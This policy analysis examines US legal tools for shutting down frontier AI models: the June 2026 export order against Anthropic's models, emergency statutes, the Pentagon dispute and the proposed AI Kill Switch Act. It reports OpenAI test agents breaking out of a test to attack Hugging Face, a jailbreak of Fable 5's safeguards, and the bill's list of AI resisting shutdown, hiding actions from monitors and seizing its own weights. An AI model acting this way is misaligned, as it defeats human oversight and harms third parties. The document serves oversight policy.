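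The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, adds that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on whether remote use of cloud software is an export. In all of them BIS said it is not, unless the user also receives the technology or source code. The opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

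The order's breadth is another problem. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked who would decide to lift the order, and on what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, called the order's legal ground "very shaky" and told Herrera and Nolan that the order might violate the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as speech.

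Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, is more sympathetic and considers the authority plausible. He sees the weights as the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. For ordinary users' access, the better argument rests on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology, and the user does receive the answer.

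But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any type of answer or controlled item. Rozenshtein also accepts that dangerous answers would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't filter them out, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of doing this. If a rival can build a rough copy of the model from enough answers, giving it access resembles transferring the model. The Harvard essay replies that distillation is like working backwards from object code, which the regulations do not treat as a release.

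A court might still have upheld the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that judges give the government considerable leeway on national security, and that some lawyers had been too quick in March to predict that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic would fail in court. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left the judge with little to block.

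Export law therefore seems most useful for keeping a copy of the weights inside the country. It is poorly suited to stopping foreigners from using a model over the internet, which is what Lutnick used it for. These legal doubts did not delay the shutdown because Anthropic obeyed first and negotiated afterwards. A company that went straight to court might have had the order suspended and kept its model online during the case.

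### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build.

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for that model, but he did not exempt Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then addressed the risks that led to the shutdown. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew exactly who the exempted users were.

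On June 30 he wrote that the two models no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that Fable 5 then passes the request to Opus 4.8. This falls well short of a safeguard that nobody can bypass, and the classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming.

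Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier and wider access to its most capable new models, and to their safeguards, before release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

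The company does not say which of these, if any, the government demanded. It had also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, given Anthropic's tests on other models. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have judged the finding by the same criteria on June 12.

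Officials also had few options between a voluntary request and a ban. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies for addressing them. One such remedy could have been an order for Anthropic to fix the jailbreak within a week while the model stayed online.

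After the order, informal government requests could carry more weight. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. In July a congressman asked Kessler how he would get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

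### Users and partners abroad

Foreign customers had no say in the order and no warning. Amazon's cloud service removed both models for "all users in all regions", according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), so customers could not avoid the order by choosing a data center outside the United States. A foreign company could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor, but it could not keep running Fable 5 because it had no copy of the model.

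The organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems probably lost the most. Many of the 111 organisations that the government had approved for Mythos were overseas. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, but did not measure by how much. The June 26 exemption restored access for some US organisations. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for international partners, who remained cut off after the export controls ended.

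The order also became a diplomatic matter because the leaders of the G7 countries met in France the following week. Amodei urged them not to split over how they regulate AI. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, wrote that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. If Anthropic is right that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, foreign attackers would have lost less than the officials hoped, because an American export order doesn't restrict that model.

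### What the order left running

Lutnick's order applied to the transfer of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights, stop a training run or turn off any chips. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. The company's American employees could lawfully keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 internally, and could have used them to help build a successor.

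This would be a serious gap if the danger came from the model itself rather than its customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's own test. A company that runs a model for its own American staff isn't exporting it, so a similar letter to OpenAI would not have required it to stop the test. A letter would also do nothing about weights that somebody had already stolen or published.

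Anyone could confirm that Anthropic had complied by trying Fable 5 and finding it unavailable. The order did not prohibit the company from running the model internally, and checking for that would have required inspectors.

The shutdown depended on Anthropic. Its staff disabled the models, and Amazon removed them from its cloud because Anthropic asked. The company had refused when officials made the same demand by telephone that afternoon, but it complied after receiving the formal order, presumably because of the penalties. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public, so defying a federal order would have been very risky. A developer with less to lose, or one based outside the United States, might have ignored the order. The government could then have prosecuted the developer or gone to court, but the model would have kept running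 until somebody with access to the servers shut it down.

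## American emergency statutes and the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The export order of June 2026 cut customers off from a model, but it could not have stopped Anthropic from training one in the United States. Several older statutes give the president emergency powers over American industry. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memo by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reviews eleven groups of legal powers, including these statutes, as a possible basis for tracking and licensing advanced AI. Its short answer is "no", but a licensing system is far more ambitious than an order to stop one training run.

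Three of these laws come closest to a power to halt: the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and section 606 of the Communications Act. (Emergency orders about electricity fall under another law, the Federal Power Act.)

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for the national defense. To use it, the president doesn't have to declare an emergency, only to judge an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" several times, and the committee that coordinates the act's use has issued guidance that counts responses to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters as national defense. Responding to a dangerous AI system would probably fit at least one of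 these categories.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. Under the priorities power, the government can make a company perform a government contract before its other work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, runs this system. Contracts are rated DO or DX. DX contracts go ahead of DO contracts, and both go ahead of unrated ones. Under the allocations power, the president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he judges necessary. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, also describes a related power to make a company accept a contract it doesn't want.

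Companies routinely deal with priority ratings, but courts have rarely considered the broader powers. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. The LawAI memo reports no use of the allocations power since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

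Title I does not mention stopping anything, so to halt a training run, officials would have to present the order as a decision about how else to use the chips. The memo describes two ways to try this. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act.

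The main objection is that Congress wrote the act to increase production, not to restrict it. Critics raised this objection in 2023, when President Biden used the act to make AI developers report on training runs and safety tests. The memo's author found the argument legally dubious in that case. The argument is much stronger against a halt, because a company can keep working while it files reports. Congress also let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so the president cannot simply use the act to take over a data center.

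Biden's reporting rule relied on Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Trump later rescinded the order behind the rule, but the power to demand information remains in the act. Officials could use it to find out which company is training what, and where, but not to stop a training run. Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Trump invoked this provision for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The memo mentions an agreed pause in AI training as one possibility, but this would work only with developers that wanted to stop.

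Most of these powers are temporary. The memo gives their expiry date as September 2025, and they lapsed during October and November of that year. Congress then revived them and, in December 2025, extended them to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A funding bill that Trump signed on September 2 moved the date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Government funding runs out on the same day, so a budget dispute could also cause the president's emergency powers over industry to lapse.

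The DPA Modernization Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the powers for five years (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also stop the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. If courts treated chips as such a material, the president could ration them across the civilian market for up to about eighteen months.

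### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual basis for American economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national.

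This law lets the president stop transactions, but only those that involve a foreign party. If a foreign group rented American chips to train a dangerous model, the president could forbid the cloud provider to serve it. The president could prohibit much less if an American company trained the model on its own chips. Officials could block foreign investment in the company or its sales abroad, which might hurt it badly, but the training run could continue.

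The foreign-threat requirement also makes attribution a legal problem. For several days after Hugging Face reported its break-in, nobody could say publicly whether the attacker was American or foreign. A president who declared an emergency then would have had to guess. The attack turned out to come from agents running at OpenAI, an American company.

IEEPA also exempts personal communications, information and "informational materials". Lawyers do not know whether model weights fall under the exemption. If they do, the president could not use the act to stop a company from sending its weights overseas. The exemption matters less for a domestic training run, where the foreign-threat requirement is the larger obstacle.

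In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs under IEEPA. Rozenshtein describes the ruling as a use of the major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt that Congress meant to grant a vast power through ambiguous words. The president can still block a foreign customer's transactions, since IEEPA expressly lets him prohibit them. But if the government applied IEEPA to an American company's training run, judges would have much the same doubts as they did about the tariffs.

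### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) has the most direct wording. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can shut down certain radio stations and electronic devices or have the government take control of them.

It is unclear which devices this power covers. They must be capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". According to the LawAI memo, this could arguably include most of the computers and data centers that AI companies use. That seems a stretch, because computers emit some radiation in this range but people don't use data centers to navigate from five miles away. A court that read the words loosely enough to cover data centers would probably have to include office computers and phones too, which would let the president shut down almost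 any computer in the country.

The memo describes such a use as unlikely and unprecedented. Even if a court allowed it, the president would be shutting down machines rather than a particular run, which would also stop other customers' work.

### The ultimatum

These powers came closest to a real test in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the company's model, Claude, and was not trying to stop the model.

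Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On Tuesday, February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to accept that language and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if he refused.

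Rozenshtein wrote the next day that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If he wanted the same model without the contractual limits, the government could say it was asking for an existing product on different terms. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, that would look much more like a new product, and the regulations generally let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought neither side had "a slam dunk" on the contractual limits.

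Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump and Hegseth turned to the government's buying power instead of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Their orders of February 27 and March 3 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, directed all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two approaches were contradictory, because a DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to national defense while the designation treated it as a danger.

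Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3, citing an "urgent national security interest". The department's chief information officer nevertheless allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. None of this required Anthropic to stop training models or serving its other customers.

The ban on Pentagon contractors doing business with Anthropic could have come closer to stopping the company's training runs. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic. If the government had enforced the ban literally, Amazon might have had to choose between the two customers, and Anthropic could have lost access to chips without any order that mentioned training.

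### What the courts did

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. A district court in California heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252 of title 10 and to the wider bans. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The table counts from the formal determination. The date of the removal order comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion.

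| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the determination |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the measures | 4 before |
| March 3 | Hegseth makes the formal determination | 0 |
| March 26 | The California judge gives Anthropic an early win | 23 |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation | 36 |
| August 27 | The California judge rules for Anthropic again, after full argument | 177 |
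| September 2 | The Pentagon's 180-day removal period ends | 183 |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the FASCSA designation | 206 |

Anthropic waited more than three weeks for its first ruling and about six months for a final ruling from either court. The D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite the case, but the removal period ended 23 days before it decided. For a company in the middle of a training run, the early rulings would matter most, because they determine whether it can keep working during the case.

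The two courts disagreed on that point. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic in March, but the D.C. Circuit's judges thought the balance favored the government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. A government trying to stop a dangerous training run could make a similar argument, because the developer's losses would again be mostly financial and officials would be claiming a threat to the public.

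The final rulings depended heavily on the wording of each law. Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" will commit sabotage or subversion, and Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract did not meet that requirement. She called the government's evidence "slim". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

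FASCSA refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held 2–1 that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery, but the majority was satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

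Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a reasonable case for deference, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. But this argument is about what the Pentagon buys. A judge who lets the government choose its own suppliers might be much less willing to let it stop a company's private work.

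Even an honest emergency order could also look like a pretext if officials have to act quickly. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, partly because Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he formally made it. They called "conclusion first and justification later" a sign of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Officials who halt a training run within hours would probably also have to write up much of their reasoning afterwards.

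The ruling may not last. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

### An order to give the chips other work

Suppose a developer needs 30 more days on a cluster of 100,000 chips to finish a model that officials consider dangerous. The Commerce Department uses Title I of the Defense Production Act to order the cluster's operator to give the computing time to other work.

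Officials could start with a priority-rated contract for work such as simulations at a national laboratory. A cloud provider that runs the cluster would struggle to refuse, because renting out computing time is its business. A developer that owns the cluster and rents to nobody could object that it doesn't supply this service. Officials would also need enough real work to fill the machines. If the laboratory could use only 60% of the chips, and training slowed in proportion, the run would take 75 days instead of 30.

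An allocation order could take the whole cluster away from the run. The operator would probably obey, since violating the act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The legal challenge would therefore come just after the order was carried out, when the chips were already idle or doing other work.

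In court, the company could argue that "allocate" does not mean "forbid". This is a better argument than disputing that the danger concerned national defense, which would probably fail. The government could answer that rationing copper in the Korean War also kept it from civilian manufacturers, and that the act allows allocation "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. But the rationed copper went to other users, and if the government leaves the chips idle, it is hard to say what it has allocated them to. If it assigns them other work only to block the run, the company can call that work a pretext.

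If a judge granted a restraining order after three days, the run could resume from its last checkpoint. If the judge followed the D.C. Circuit's approach of April 2026, the cluster could stay unavailable for months. The developer might then move its checkpoint to another cluster that the government's order did not cover. Officials could try to forbid the developer from continuing the run anywhere, but that order would ban training rather than allocate a particular facility. Title I does not clearly give them the power to ban training, and the AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors have asked Congress to create it.

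## The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the federal government a specific power to shut down AI models, so officials would not have to rely on laws written for exports or copper. The bill covers models in use and does not mention training. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee.

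The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. The DHS secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that helps defend civilian networks.

### Which companies it binds

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A developer that owns its chips therefore can't escape by pointing to its lower costs. To fall under the bill, a company must also meet three conditions:

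- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from such technology in the previous calendar year.

These conditions exempt start-ups and universities. They also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a very powerful model but sells nothing, although such a laboratory could be just as dangerous.

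DHS would have to issue rules revising the definitions of who and what the bill covers within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, model capabilities and how developers release model weights. Annual revision makes sense because computing gets cheaper, so a model that costs $100 million to train this year may cost much less in a few years.

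### What a company must be able to do

DHS would have 90 days to issue rules requiring each company to maintain four abilities: to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, adds the ability to throttle a model (slow it down or limit its computing power), but the bill would only require DHS to consider including this in the rules.

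When DHS writes the rules, it would have to consider a graduated framework for responding to evidence of a credible risk before an incident happens. The response would grow with the danger. A company might first throttle (slow) the model, then disable one capability, such as writing attack code, then suspend the model. The framework also includes moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

The bill sets no time limit for any of this. A company that needed three days to stop its model might still be able to claim it had the required ability, unless DHS wrote a deadline into its rules. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, but those are due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules.

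### When DHS could order a shutdown

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count, if they happen outside testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
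- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

DHS could not issue the order merely because an incident seemed likely. But only the second kind of event requires someone to be hurt, so the secretary could act before a disaster if the model had already resisted shutdown or hidden something from its monitors.

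Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could block it. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would help investigators, but the dangerous model would still exist after the shutdown.

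DHS would then have to check the company's claim through an audit, technical data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The June order against Anthropic had no such requirement. An inspection might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI missed in July.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider a shutdown, and DHS would have five days to answer. The model would stay off in the meantime, and the request would fail if DHS didn't answer. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the text doesn't require it to wait for DHS first. That court took 36 days to deny Anthropic's request to suspend its supply-chain designation, so a company that disputed a shutdown could lose a month of business even if it eventually won.

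### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as a direct response to recent incidents of AI models acting beyond their intended limits. But the copy on Lieu's website is timestamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack. The drafters presumably had other dangers in mind, and the bill's definitions fit the attack badly.

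The biggest obstacle is the exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing", because the agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did, including the break-in, was part of an attempt to score well on the test. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could claim the exclusion even after its test got out of control. Broadband Breakfast also treats the question as open.

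The rule about revenue and customers causes much more trouble if "such technology" means the particular model than if it means large AI models in general, which OpenAI sells. The research model that ran most of the agents had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, came out in 2026 and so had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. On that reading, the bill would exempt every new model, including Claude Fable 5, until at least the January after its launch. A court would probably reject such a strange result, but Congress could remove the doubt by changing a few words.

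DHS could fix the definitions of companies and models by rule, but not the exclusion for testing. That exclusion is part of the definition of an incident, which the bill gives DHS no power to revise. Congress would have to narrow the exclusion, for example by limiting it to tests that stay inside a controlled environment.

Even without these gaps, the bill would have done little to prevent the break-in. It gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found the takeover of its internal server on July 5. If it had treated the takeover as a reportable incident, the report would have been due on July 20, nine days after the break-in. California's deadline for the most urgent incidents is 24 hours.

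The June case also falls outside the emergency power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had died, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. At most, officials had evidence of a credible risk, which could justify a step under the graduated framework but not an emergency order. An administration facing a similar case might use export law again, since the bill would leave that power in place.

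### What the order would not reach

An emergency order could go only to a company that meets the bill's conditions. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2026) point out that the model's developer may not be the party with technical control over a shutdown. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once, with more coordination between the parties responsible for them.

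A cloud company that sells access to someone else's large model could fall under the bill if it earned enough from doing so. One that only rents out chips would have a good argument that it doesn't operate the AI system running on them. The bill gives DHS no power over utilities, or over data-center owners as such, so officials could not use it to have a developer's electricity cut if the developer refused to stop.

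It is less clear whether the secretary could stop a training run. None of the four abilities includes this, but the secretary could try to order it anyway, because the order "may include" the listed actions and the text doesn't limit it to them. A model partway through training may also have already used more than $100 million of computing power. But a covered incident must occur before the secretary can issue an order, so officials would have no grounds for one if they only feared what a model would be able to do once it was finished.

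The Act would give DHS little control over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. DHS could make a large company stop hosting its own copy, but the company has no control over copies on other people's machines. Someone running one of those copies for personal use would be exempt, and a criminal group is unlikely to meet the $500 million revenue threshold. Lieu's argument for urgency concerns closed-weight models instead. In August he told CNBC that "advanced closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorized hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

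### Is $20 million a day enough?

A company that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations would cost up to $2 million a day. The table compares the higher penalty with what a company earns from its models.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum penalty as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | About 1,460% |
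| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $40 billion | $110 million | About 18% |

At up to $20 million a day, the penalty for defying an order for a month could exceed a year's revenue for the smallest company under the bill. A company earning $40 billion a year could pay $600 million for the same month while taking in $3.3 billion. If the model brought in half of that company's revenue, obeying the order would cost about $55 million a day in lost sales, more than the maximum penalty. The lost profit would be smaller, since running a model also costs money, but for a very profitable model, defying the order could still cost less than obeying it. A penalty set as a percentage of daily revenue would avoid this.

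A company would face pressure beyond the fine. DHS could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a federal judge to order compliance, and executives who ignored the order could be jailed for contempt. Customers and investors might also leave a company that kept a dangerous model running against a federal order. But going to court takes time, and the fine requires notice and a hearing. The bill also has no criminal penalties, unlike the law under which Anthropic switched off its models within hours in June.

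A less noticed clause may weaken the penalties further. The bill does not count a failure to comply as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form or a faulty log, but as written it could also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, provided the company fixed the mechanism in that time.

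### The case for the bill

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the bill's backers, argues that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. The July attack supports his argument. OpenAI was willing to stop its agents and owned the machines they ran on, yet it needed ten days from the first halted runs to the last known checkpoint. A company required to maintain a shutdown capability year-round might have had a better inventory of where its models were running.

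This duty is useful even if DHS never issues an order, because the company's own engineers could use the same controls as soon as they saw a problem. Without it, an uncooperative or disorganized company might discover during an emergency that it had no quick way to comply.

Lieu defends the order itself by arguing that Washington already shuts down models, and does it badly. He writes in *AI already too powerful we need kill switch* that officials improvised in June with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He says they had no risk thresholds and, as Rasser also argued, no option between inaction and a ban. Rozenshtein made a similar complaint at the time. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his view is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it.

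Supporters also expect the bill to help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and thinks developers who can control their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for customers such as banks and hospitals, but if controls were a strong selling point, companies would have good reason to build them without a law.

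The public seems to support at least the part of the bill that requires a guaranteed shutdown capability. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favored such a requirement. The figure doesn't show how many of them would trust DHS to decide when to use that capability. ControlAI, another supporter, calls the bill a great step but wants more done about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

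### Too slow, and too low a standard?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the main case against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion. He is right about the July attack, because for several days nobody knew which company to send an order to. His objection is weaker against the duty on companies, because their engineers wouldn't have to wait for the government. It also matters less if an incident develops over weeks, or if a company knows about the danger and keeps selling the model.

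Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. The bill risks this because it requires companies to have certain abilities but doesn't require anyone to test them under pressure. A company could write a shutdown plan, pass an inspection and never practice the shutdown. But companies might not compete on safety without a rule either, and DHS would have to renew the requirements every year. A rule that made companies demonstrate a full shutdown within a set number of minutes would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

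His third concern is that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. The Reason article compares this to commercial drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak drone industry. The comparison is poor because this bill would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. He is right, however, that the bill's reach would be limited. DHS could penalize a foreign company that did business in the United States, but it could not easily stop a model running in Shanghai.

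### Who decides, and what goes off

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when this would be justified. Lieu and Moran's text answers the first question well by having the DHS secretary decide after consulting two named officials.

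The secretary could order a company to shut down "such technology", but the bill doesn't explain whether this means one version of a model or every version built from the same weights. An order naming Fable 5, for example, might leave Mythos 5 running. In July, an order naming only GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off paying customers and left most of the attacking agents running.

The act is too broad about when the secretary can order a shutdown. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires no minimum harm, and an AI agent that ignores an instruction while booking a flight is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The act's own examples are more serious, and the order must be proportionate, so a court would probably strike down a shutdown over a wrong flight. But the vague definition still gives the secretary a lot of discretion in the first week, when only a court can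 pause the order.

This matters most if the secretary acts in bad faith. An administration could use the power to punish a company whose politics it dislikes. That fear has some basis, since a federal judge found in the supply-chain case that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. Thierer calls a mandated kill switch over an information system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and sees First Amendment problems with it. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped the idea, partly over free speech concerns.

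Supporters can reply that an abusive administration already has export letters and procurement bans, and that this bill would at least require a named incident and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court. This reply is weakened because the bill neither limits those older powers nor sets a deadline for the report. Requiring DHS to get a judge's approval to keep a model off beyond a short initial period would protect companies without slowing the first order.

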